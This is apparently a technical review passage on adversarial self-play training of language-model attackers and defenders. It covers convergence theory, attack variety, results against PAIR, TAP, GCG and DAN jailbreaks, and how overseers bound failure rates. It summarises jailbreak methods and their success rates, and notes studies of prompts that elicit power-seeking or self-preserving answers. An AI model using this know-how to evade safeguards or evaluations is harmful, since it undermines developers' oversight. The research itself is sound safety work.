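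Compared with its own baseline, Self-RedTeam nearly halves the failure rate on HarmBench in both papers that tested it, and it no longer appears to over-refuse. *Learning to Attack and Defend* concludes that AdvGRPO's defenders answer more XSTest requests than Self-RedTeam's or AdvGame's, but none of the three methods changed that rate by more than about two points from its own baseline. AdvGame still reduces failures on harmful prompts the most, by 85% on HarmBench and 72% on DAN, compared with 75% and 39% for AdvGRPO.

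Neither paper resolves the disagreement about Self-RedTeam on DAN. Different judges probably don't explain it, since the two papers' figures for the original model are close. Paulus and colleagues tested a copy of the trained model that its developers had supplied by December 2025, which may differ from the version presented at ICML in 2026.

Fixed collections of prompts also favour defenders that have learned to recognise familiar attacks, so Paulus and colleagues tried methods that adapt to the defender. PAIR, which has a language model refine a prompt after each failure, succeeded on 45.0% of HarmBench goals against the original Qwen model, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. Self-RedTeam did slightly better than AdvGame against GCG, which searches for strings of characters that are often unreadable. GCG succeeded on 61.6% of goals against the original model, 23.4% against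 Self-RedTeam and 25.3% against AdvGame. AdvGame's KL penalty had kept its attacker close to readable text, so its defender had little training against such strings.

### Does a learning defender keep attacks varied?

Liu and colleagues attribute the 17.8% gain in attack variety under self-play to the defender learning to resist each successful attack, which forces the attacker to find others. That figure is based on the similarity of sentence embeddings. GPT-4o also sorted the attacks into 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic made up more than 30% under self-play. Accounting for uneven use, the attacker had the equivalent of 1.9 tactics with a fixed defender and 4.6 under self-play.

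In Tava's frozen-defender experiment, by contrast, defender updates only delayed the loss of variety. The disagreement could be partly due to how long each study ran. If Tava had stopped at iteration 12, when the planned measurements ended, the results would have seemed to support Liu and colleagues.

The studies also measured different things. Tava compared several attacks on the same goal. Liu and colleagues compared attacks written from many different seeds, so an attacker that stays close to its seeds will look varied even if it always uses the same disguise. When trained against a fixed defender, their attacker turned many seeds into requests about disinformation campaigns, and late in training only about 60% of its prompts kept the original intent. Some of the 17.8% may therefore reflect a wider range of subjects. The count of tactics is better evidence of a wider range of methods,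 although it depends on GPT-4o's labels.

Liu and colleagues also cite perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The original model's perplexity was 24.7 on the self-play attacks and 8.6 on the others. They take the higher perplexity as a sign of new strategies, but awkward or confusing wording would raise it too.

If the difference in variety is real, the defender's strength is a likely cause. Each of Tava's defender updates used at most 96 pairs of replies and changed only a small set of added parameters. Most of the co-trained attacker's messages kept working, so training put little pressure on it to change its most common opening. Self-RedTeam updates all of the model's parameters throughout training, and the attacker's success rate declines as the defender improves, so a common attack is more likely to stop working.

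The attackers also had different tasks. Tava's attacker wrote attacks for the same 96 goals in every iteration and earned a reward only for success. Self-RedTeam's attacker drew on 26,000 seeds and earned a reward for preserving their intent. It had to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless requests look harmful, so a single template is less likely to work for both kinds of seed.

Private reasoning also seems to help keep attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues removed it from self-play, the attacks became the least varied in their comparison even though the defender was still learning, so a changing defender was not enough on its own to maintain variety. Paulus and colleagues predicted that sharing parameters between attacker and defender would also reduce variety. Self-RedTeam's results give no sign of this, but neither paper compared shared and separate models with everything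 else held constant.

Comparing several of Self-RedTeam's attacks on each seed, as Tava did for each goal, would show whether the disguises themselves stay varied. Training Tava's defender for longer would test whether a stronger defender prevents the loss or only delays it further.

Variety is meant to help the defender resist attacks it hasn't seen, and the evidence that it does is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, without the extra fine-tuning, self-play with private reasoning led to a failure rate of 4.0% on DAN, compared with 8.2% for self-play without private reasoning. On HarmBench, the version without private reasoning did slightly better, at 3.1% compared with 4.6%.

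## Whether co-training converges

A co-training run can converge in three senses. It can reach a reward plateau, where the attacker's and defender's scores stop changing. It can reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither model could raise its score by changing only its own strategy. Or it can produce a robust defender, which withstands attackers it was not trained against. Developers can see a plateau on a chart, but they need robustness, and the theoretical argument that co-training produces it depends on reaching an equilibrium.

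### Why an equilibrium defender is safe

Liu and colleagues base Self-RedTeam, their self-play method, on a theorem about a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a judge gives the reply a reward between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply earns −1, a refusal earns 0, and a safe, useful reply can earn more. The defender tries to raise the average reward and the attacker tries to lower it. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt earns at least 0 and is therefore safe.

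1. A defender that refuses everything earns zero against any attacker. At equilibrium the defender can't gain by switching to that strategy, so its average reward $V$ must already be at least zero.
2. Suppose its reply to some prompt earned less than zero. The attacker could send that prompt every time and push the average below zero, and so below $V$.
3. The attacker would gain from that change, which an equilibrium rules out. So there is no such prompt.

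The conclusion covers prompts that the attacker never sends. It is enough that the attacker could send them.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt. Language models usually sample their replies, in which case the same argument limits only the average reward for each prompt. For example, if $V$ is zero and safe replies to a prompt earn 0.5, a defender that answers that prompt unsafely a third of the time still averages zero. An equilibrium rules out such unsafe replies only on prompts the attacker sends, because there the defender would earn more by refusing instead.

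### What the proof takes for granted

"Safe" in the theorem means that the judge didn't score the reply −1. If the judge misses a whole category of harm, an equilibrium defender may answer every request in that category.

The second step also needs an attacker that can send any prompt and will find the one that works. Trained attackers fall well short of this, even before they start to repeat themselves. A KL penalty keeps them close to ordinary text. Paulus and colleagues, who developed AdvGame, deliberately focus on natural-language attacks and suggest leaving unreadable strings to filters that detect improbable text. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes single messages, so even a perfect equilibrium of its game would not show whether the defender can resist attacks that build up over a conversation.

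The theorem assumes a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Self-RedTeam's full reward isn't zero-sum, because both roles earn something for following the required format, and the attacker earns something for preserving the intent of its seed request, at no cost to the defender. Liu and colleagues propose treating these rewards as rules about which strategies are allowed. For example, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Within these rules the game is zero-sum again, and they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged.

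The proof of that conclusion has to change, because its first step relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rules forbid. A defender that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one safely could take its place. Such a defender exists in principle, but nobody knows how to build one, while a model that always refuses is easy to build. The guarantee also now covers only attackers that obey the rules.

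In practice, training enforces the rules through penalties of limited size. Liu and colleagues cite a standard result that large enough penalties bring the solution close to that of the constrained game. They judge their penalties large enough partly because the defender's share of harmless replies settles near 100% in training. That share is measured on attacks in the training mix, so it can't show how the defender would do against an attacker with a different strategy.

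Paulus and colleagues reject the zero-sum form altogether and derive an equilibrium for their own game, in which both players pay a KL penalty. The equilibrium defender has the same form as the ideal attacker under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Every reply the starting model could give, including harmful ones, keeps some probability. The amount depends on how clearly the judge separates good replies from bad. Suppose the starting model gives a harmful reply half the time and a safe one otherwise. In AdvGame, a judge that prefers the safe reply 99% of the time implies a reward gap of $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or 4.6. With $\beta = 0.1$, the equilibrium defender then gives the harmful reply with a probability of about $10^{-20}$. If the judge prefers the safe reply only 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2 and the equilibrium defender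 gives the harmful reply 12% of the time. So a KL-regularised game can reach its equilibrium exactly and still leave the defender unsafe where the judge only weakly prefers safe replies.

The remaining assumption is that training reaches an equilibrium at all. Liu and colleagues say plainly that their theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### A game in which training never arrives

*Learning to Attack and Defend* compares co-training to generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces artificial data and another tries to tell it from real data. Research on those networks supplies a very simple game that ordinary training fails to solve:

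$$\min_x \max_y \; xy.$$

Suppose a red-teaming attacker has two disguises, fiction and a professional pretext, and the defender can guard more closely against one only by guarding less closely against the other. Let $x$ be how far the attacker leans towards fiction, with negative values for the professional pretext, and let $y$ be how far the defender leans towards guarding against fiction. The defender's reward is $xy$, which is positive when it guards against the disguise in use. The only equilibrium is at $x = 0$ and $y = 0$, where the attacker favours neither disguise and the defender guards equally against both.

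If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel and leave

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100}$, or 2.70, so the distance itself has grown by a factor of 1.64.

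| Step | Attacker's lean ($x$) | Defender's lean ($y$) | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 16 | −0.03 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 32 | −1.17 | −0.06 | 1.17 |
| 47 | −0.04 | −1.26 | 1.26 |
| 63 | 1.37 | −0.01 | 1.37 |
| 100 | −1.41 | −0.85 | 1.64 |

The attacker starts with fiction, and the defender learns to guard against it. By step 16 the attacker has abandoned fiction, and by step 32 it relies on the professional pretext, so the defender shifts its guard to match. At step 63 the attacker is using fiction again and the defender no longer guards against it, much as at the start. Both players have improved against their current opponent at every step, but neither has made lasting progress. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. With steps of 0.01, a full cycle takes 628 steps and increases the distance by about 3%, compared with 37% before.

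Taking turns helps somewhat. If the defender responds to the attacker's new position instead of the old one, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.976 and 1.026 forever. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that with alternating updates the players' positions remain bounded but don't approach the equilibrium. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) finds that plain gradient descent diverges with simultaneous updates and enters a limit cycle with alternating ones. In AdvGRPO, each turn lasts ten steps. In the toy game, a turn of that length amounts to a single step of size 1, and the players return to where they started after six rounds.

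A penalty for moving away from a starting point can stop the cycling. If each player in the toy game is also penalised by $0.05$ times the square of its own lean, simultaneous steps of 0.1 shrink their distance from the equilibrium to 0.61 of its original size after 100 steps. Here the penalty is centred on the equilibrium. If it pulled the attacker towards $x = 1$ instead, the players would settle at about $x = 0.01$ and $y = 0.10$. A KL penalty works on the same principle, so it can make training settle but also change where it settles.

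### Averages and old opponents

With alternating updates, the average of all past positions approaches the equilibrium. In the toy game, its distance from the equilibrium is at most about 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves convergence at this kind of rate, proportional to one over the number of steps, for bilinear games with an interior equilibrium, where each player uses all its options. With simultaneous updates, the average does not converge, because the spiral grows faster than averaging can cancel it. By step 1,000, the players are 145 units from the equilibrium and their average is still 1.4 units away.

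For a language model, the average that the theory describes is a defender that picks one of its past versions at random for each request. Developers are unlikely to run hundreds of old models, so they use substitutes. AdvGame keeps a running average of recent versions' parameters and uses the averaged model both to generate training data and as the finished model. When the latest model generated the data instead, the Qwen defender's failure rate rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench's adversarial prompts and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak's. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the latest model can overfit to recent changes. The result fits the theory, but averaging parameters isn't the same as averaging strategies, and the benefit may come from less noisy updates rather than from damping cycles.

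Another substitute is to keep training against old opponents. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to all of its opponent's past play. A defender that has faced attacks framed as fiction in half of past rounds and professional pretexts in the other half must therefore resist both. *CoER* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, trains its defender on a mixture of clean tasks and tasks with sampled opponents. It also keeps attackers after this stage, has stronger teacher models complete tasks under their attacks, and fine-tunes the final defender on the results.

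Old opponents are also useful for testing, because a defender's score against its current attacker can't show whether it has forgotten how to resist earlier attacks. The invented table below gives the success rate of each round's attacks against each round's defender.

| Attacks from | Defender after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Round 2 | 55% | 10% | 35% |
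| Round 3 | 60% | 55% | 10% |

The top row shows that the defender has lost most of what it learned in round 1. Averaged over all three attackers, the final defender's failure rate is 35%. A developer who measures only the latest attacks sees a 10% failure rate every time and may wrongly conclude that training has converged.

*Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026), a position paper that offers no new algorithm, proposes using this kind of table in training. The approach draws on work on wargame strategies. To avoid overfitting to a single rival, it would maintain a population of attackers and a population of defenders, score every member against all its opponents, and let the two populations take turns evolving.

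*Peer Pressure* (2026) trains populations of models for code security and for resistance to jailbreaks. Each member is a small set of parameters added to the same frozen model. A tournament periodically removes the weakest member and replaces it with one derived from stronger ones. Training scores each member relative to peers that faced the same conditions, so the population supplies the baseline that GRPO gets from a group of samples. The paper measures progress against an outside attacker kept out of training and against opponents from earlier in the run, so a defender can't appear to improve merely because the attacker it trains against has stalled.

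### Whether red-teaming really goes in circles

The toy game cycles because the defender's best move reverses whenever the attacker changes sides. Red-teaming may not work this way, because refusing to help with a bomb is the right reply however often attackers ask, and whether they ask directly or in a story. Paulus and colleagues rely on this when they argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium. If the defender can choose its reply to each prompt separately, its best strategy doesn't depend on the attacker. Once the defender learns that strategy, the attacker has a fixed target.

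Real defenders differ from this ideal in two ways. First, one set of parameters produces all their replies, so training on one disguise can weaken the defence against another. Second, they have to infer the seed request and whether it was harmful from the rewritten prompt, while the equilibrium defender in AdvGame's derivation knows both. A question about which medicines are dangerous together could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. If the attacker can turn a harmful seed and a harmless one into the same prompt, the best reply depends on how often it starts from each, and can reverse as in the toy game.

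The amount of cycling in co-training therefore depends largely on how much defenders forget and how often intent cannot be determined. Old attacks that start working again would be direct evidence of forgetting. A rise and fall in rewards is weaker evidence, because either model could be learning faster for a while.

### Flat rewards and working attacks

In the AdvGRPO run that *Learning to Attack and Defend* charts, the attacker begins with high rewards because it has a head start. The defender then improves, the attacker's reward falls, and both fluctuate until they settle after about 500 steps. The defender's helpfulness on harmless requests stays high throughout. By the usual standard, the run is successful and stable.

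Co-training didn't produce a defender that resists unfamiliar attacks. DAN jailbreak prompts still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Training until the rewards settled may not have helped, since defenders trained for only 300 steps did about as well on DAN. *Learning to Attack and Defend* recommends making up for the attacker's narrow range by adding jailbreaks from outside the game or training the attacker against a varied pool of defenders.

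Self-RedTeam shows a larger gap. The defender's rate of harmless replies approached 100% in training, but the finished defenders gave harmful replies to between 21% and 54% of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts, depending on the model. According to the theorem, every prompt gets a safe reply at an equilibrium. If the training judge would also call the WildJailbreak replies harmful, the players had stopped improving against each other before reaching an equilibrium, and an unrestricted attacker could still gain by using any of these prompts.

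A plateau can be a warning sign. When Liu and colleagues trained a defender on a fixed set of attacks, it reached near-perfect harmlessness faster than the self-play defender but did worse on most collections of unfamiliar adversarial prompts. Their training schedule also contributes to flat curves, because it shrinks the updates to about a third of their original size by step 200, when training stops. Both models would have slowed down whether or not they were near an equilibrium.

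The defender's training loss can be equally misleading. In the co-trained version of Tava's experiment on the causes of lost variety, the defender's loss fell from 0.616 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.06 in the last two. In the final five rounds, the defender favoured the refusal over the harmful answer more than the untrained model did in every training pair checked. Yet 57% to 65% of the attacker's new messages still worked. The defender had fitted its training pairs without learning to refuse the next batch of attacks. It could also have made one particular harmful answer much less likely while still giving a similar answer in other words.

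The earlier runs in Tava's reproduction also moved in the attacker's favour. The median success rate against the current defender rose from 4.2% in the first three updates to 40.1% in the last three. The defender was losing, but the contest was not fair because the defender trained much less than the attacker.

*CoDeL* (2026), another defence against prompt injection, reports the opposite trend. Over ten rounds of co-training, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. In a control run against a frozen defender, it rose from 27.3% to 66.2%, so the attacker could learn. In a second control run, the defender trained against a fixed set of attacks, whose success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero.

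That zero is the clearest example of an uninformative plateau, because the defender had run out of attacks to learn from. The 3.2% is better evidence because the attacker was still searching, but it could still be low because the attacker was stuck near strategies that had worked in earlier rounds. Ruling that out would require an attacker that didn't share this history.

### Attackers the defender has never met

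Paulus and colleagues ran such attackers against their finished models. They tried PAIR and TAP, which both write readable prompts, as well as GCG, and gave AdvGame's own attacker ten attempts per goal. Only GCG needs access to the target's internal workings. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench goals.

| Attack method | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
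| TAP | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 34.4% | 15.9% | 9.7% |

AdvGame's defender did about as well against PAIR as against the attacker it had trained with, which is good evidence that it learned more than how to beat one opponent. Results were similar for the Qwen defender, against which TAP succeeded on 10.0% of goals and AdvGame's attacker on 11.3%. GCG, whose strings are often unreadable and unlike anything AdvGame's attacker writes, did better against both defenders.

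Defenders don't resist all readable attacks equally well, however. The same Llama defender that held PAIR to 9.1% failed on 42.0% of the DAN prompts, which are older than the defender and don't adapt to it. The gap is large, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed. Even if PAIR and TAP were new to the defender, they may resemble AdvGame's attacker more closely than DAN does, since all three have a language model rewrite a harmful request.

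Liu and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam against attackers it had not trained with. Across the three sizes of Qwen model, PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51% in relative terms, and the success rate of AutoDAN, another automated search for prompts, fell by 13% to 40%. X-Teaming, which plans whole conversations, remained far more dangerous. The share of goals it achieved fell from 88% to 62% against the smallest model and from 76% to 66% against the largest. Self-RedTeam's game has no multi-turn conversations, so its attacker could not have found these failures.

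These tests use existing methods, and Paulus and colleagues ran theirs with default settings. A stronger test would train a new attacker against the finished, frozen defender. How much the new attacker outperformed the co-trained one would also indicate roughly how far the pair was from equilibrium. Such a test may well find more weaknesses, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defence can defeat many of the defences proposed against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

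It is also unclear how much of the defender's improvement depends on the attacker improving. Paulus and colleagues trained one defender against an attacker that learned only to follow the required format. The table gives the Qwen model's failure rates on adversarial prompts.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained against a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
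| Trained against a learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Training against the fixed attacker produced nearly all of the improvement on HarmBench and more than 80% of it on the other two collections. Letting the attacker learn too halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak and cut those on DAN by about a third. So co-training made a real difference, but most of the benefit came from training on rewritten requests with a good preference judge.

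### What each side pays

If neither side can win outright, the resources needed for attack and defence matter more than whether any attack exists. The published figures mainly cover defence. Liu and colleagues report that self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training a defender on fixed attacks, because the attacker's outputs increased the number of training samples by half, but it needed no extra memory. With their additional fine-tuning, the difference in time disappeared, and both methods took about three and a half hours on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

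Their experiments typically ran for two to four hours on four H200 graphics processors, or 8 to 16 processor-hours. AdvGame allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 of the same processors, or 768 processor-hours. CoER used 56 processors for its reinforcement learning stage and 16 for each stage of fine-tuning, but doesn't report the total compute used for online training or for generating the teachers' examples. The models and tasks differ, so these amounts aren't a sound basis for ranking the methods.

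None of these figures measures how much effort it takes to break the finished defender. An attacker can start with PAIR, which needs no training, and can stop at the first success. The developer has to cover many kinds of attack and keep the model useful, but has to do that training only once, while each attacker may have to search separately. A useful measure would be the number of attempts, or the amount of computing, that a new attacker needs to reach a given success rate. If this kept rising from one round of co-training to the next, the defence would be improving even if its failure rate never reached zero.

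### Robustness or an arms race

The strongest argument for lasting robustness is that a defender's lessons can accumulate. The right reply to a clearly harmful request stays the same when attackers change tactics, so a capable defender doesn't have to unlearn it. Training against past opponents and averaging can limit forgetting. AdvGame's defenders held new attackers of a familiar kind to a success rate of about 10%, and CoDeL's attacker succeeded less and less easily even while it was still learning. On this view, co-training doesn't need to reach an exact equilibrium. A developer needs successful attacks to become rare and difficult, and can add attack types that the game left out, such as conversations.

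One argument that the arms race will last is that attackers can keep adapting after the developer releases a fixed model. At a true equilibrium, adapting would gain them nothing, because the defender's guarantee would already cover every prompt. Short of equilibrium, they can look for attacks that the training attacker missed. The evidence suggests that it misses many, including unreadable strings, multi-turn conversations and old jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style. Extending the training game to cover one of these closes that gap, but new abilities and new kinds of input open others.

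Current results fit the second account better for attacks in general, and the first for attacks similar to those in training. Neither the theorem nor a reward plateau is enough to show which account is right. A more informative experiment would save a copy of the defender after each round of co-training and test each copy against a newly trained attacker with the same computing budget. If the attacker's success rate kept falling from one copy to the next, that would support lasting robustness. If it levelled off well above zero while the training rewards looked settled, the defender would have learned little beyond how to beat the attacker it trained with.

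## What the search for failures tells an overseer

When an attacker finds a failure, an overseer can check it by reading the target's reply, deciding whether the judge was right to flag it, and sending the same prompt again to see how often the target fails. One confirmed failure proves that the target can fail and provides a prompt that can trigger the failure.

A search for failures doesn't show how often the target will fail in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that an optimised search can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. A search can also miss common failures, because it explores the wrong kind of input or stops before it reaches the best attacks. So an overseer whose attacker finds nothing has to work out how much that result rules out.

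### No failures in 3,000 attacks

Suppose each attack succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that an empty search leaves plausible, the overseer can set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$. For 3,000 attacks,

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001.$$

If the true rate were above 0.1%, more than 95% of searches this long would find at least one failure. The overseer can therefore put the rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The bound is roughly $3/n$ for any large $n$, because $\log 0.05$ is close to −3.

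| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column is accurate only if people use the target the way the attacker does, which is rarely true. Most users aren't trying to cause harm, so the real rate may be far lower. But the bound covers only the distribution of attacks that this attacker writes, so a determined person with a method the attacker never tried may succeed most of the time.

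Repetition weakens the bound further. If the 3,000 attacks consist of 100 templates used 30 times each, and all the attacks from one template succeed or fail together, the search contains only 100 independent trials and the bound rises to about 3%. This is a realistic worry because trained attackers often settle on one opening. Errors by the judge also weaken the bound. Even if all 3,000 attacks are independent, a judge that catches only half of the real failures doubles the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, the search puts no bound on how often that harm occurs.

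An attacker that learns from its failures doesn't make independent attempts, so an overseer needs to know how much effort went into the search. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that can try out attacks on the defender before submitting a final one. In one experiment, an internal "helpful-only" model, which doesn't refuse requests, tried to get a GPT-5 series model to disregard its developer's instructions. The attacker's success rate rose with the number of calls it could make to the defender, as did that of simple repeated sampling. An attacker that finds nothing in a small number of calls might well succeed with more.

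### An early test on rare failures

Random testing needs far more samples when failures are rare, as Ziegler and colleagues found in 2022. Working at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, they wanted to see how close adversarial training could bring a system to never failing.

The researchers built a system that continued three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction. A generator proposed the next sentence, and a classifier with 304 million parameters rejected that sentence if it seemed to involve an injury to a character. A failure was a sentence that did involve an injury but that the classifier let through. The researchers chose injury because people can recognise it without special training.

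The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples. The researchers then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors wrote deceptive examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and contractors then rewrote more examples with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

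To compare the classifiers, people labelled 100,033 ordinary continuations, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. The estimated failure rate of the whole system was 3.0 in 100,000 before adversarial training and 2.2 in 100,000 afterwards, and both uncertainty ranges extended down to zero. By a rough calculation, the researchers would have needed about three million labelled continuations per classifier for an even chance of detecting a difference that small.

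Much of this reliability came from a strict threshold, not adversarial training. The classifiers rejected any sentence they rated more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This discarded roughly a quarter of harmless sentences, but the generator could produce others, and readers noticed almost no loss of quality. Few systems can refuse that often without annoying their users.

Since random testing couldn't separate the classifiers, Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long contractors needed to find a failure. The average rose from 13 minutes against the original classifier to 26 minutes against the final one when contractors used the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 when they didn't. Search time is a practical measure for an overseer because it estimates how much effort an attack takes and requires far fewer labels than a random test, but it depends on who is searching.

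Ziegler made this point himself a few months later. Writing as dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, he said the team's original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the random failure rate. A colleague using the tool also needed only about 40 minutes to write a continuation that the final classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious, even though a character plainly and violently dies in it.

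The contractors had mostly found borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that someone had been hurt the day before. Their instructions encouraged this by asking them to get the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. Many also found a simple tactic and reused it, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks made with the tool. dmz suspected that the classifier had largely learned to recognise the style of these attacks. If so, the doubled search time showed that the job had become harder for one group of people using one tool and one set of instructions, but it was little evidence about failures in general.

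The project also illustrates why an overseer needs to ask what caused a failure. A small classifier may let an injury through because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would probably do better. But the team was worried about catastrophes that a system would need considerable skill to cause, so dmz proposed studying tasks in which only a competent model can fail badly.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

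A test that finds no failures can still show how close the target came to failing. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the target complies with a prompt once in 1,000 tries and refuses the rest, the elicitation probability is 0.1%, and a test that sends the prompt once will almost always record a refusal.

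The riskiest prompt in a large sample tends to be worse than the riskiest in a small one. Jones and colleagues found that this increase is often regular enough to extrapolate. In the invented example below, a developer measures the first two rows and forecasts the other three.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt works on one try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
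| 10,000 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The first two probabilities are $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, so the exponent shrank by a third when the number of prompts grew tenfold. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the next probability is $10^{-2.67}$, or about 1 in 464. If the developer had sent each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the target would almost certainly have passed.

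The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The method gives a prompt with elicitation probability $p$ the score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Among high-scoring prompts, the logarithm of the share that exceed a given score is often close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative. If one prompt in $n$ scores above $\psi_n$, then

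$$-\log n = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

Solving for $\psi_n$ and converting the score back to a probability $p_n$ gives

$$-\log p_n = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, the right-hand side shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. The developer fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger values of $n$.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusals wrote the prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the riskiest among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models.

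The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ones. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind for an overseer. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny.

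Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate from the model's word probabilities with little compute. But a real user would accept any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

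The researchers also used the method to forecast behavior outside of attacks. They generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions developers use to adapt a model to a job, and looked for ones that made Claude choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer under any prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. On questions where no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 14 and 18 points.

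Risk can also build up without any especially risky prompt. The probability of at least one failure in $n$ uses is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful reply, the target has a 63% chance of failing at least once. An overseer who looked only for prompts that reliably break the target would miss this.

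Forecasts can also help direct an automated search. With a fixed budget, a developer could use a cheap attacker to write many prompts or an expensive one to write fewer, better prompts. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

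All of this assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts users send. Jones and colleagues didn't test cases where the distributions differ, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They also extrapolated across three orders of magnitude at most, while a popular service may receive billions of prompts. They suggest running the method on live traffic so the forecasts can follow changes in what users ask. But an overseer would then learn about a new kind of attack only after someone had started using it.

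### People and programs as attackers

Whether a search represents the attacks a target will face depends partly on who carries it out. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compares manual and automated attacks using data from Crucible, a free website where people try to break protected language models. The researchers' company, Dreadnode, runs the site. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges, such as extracting information the model was supposed to protect.

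Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of their work on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand. Automation worked best on challenges that required systematic exploration. On some that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster.

The gap doesn't show that attacker models outperform people. "Automated" here means that a program sent the queries, and a person may have written them all. Users also chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may have been more skilled. The classification also makes automation look better, because one of its rules counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual. Someone who tried five prompts and gave up therefore counts as a manual failure.

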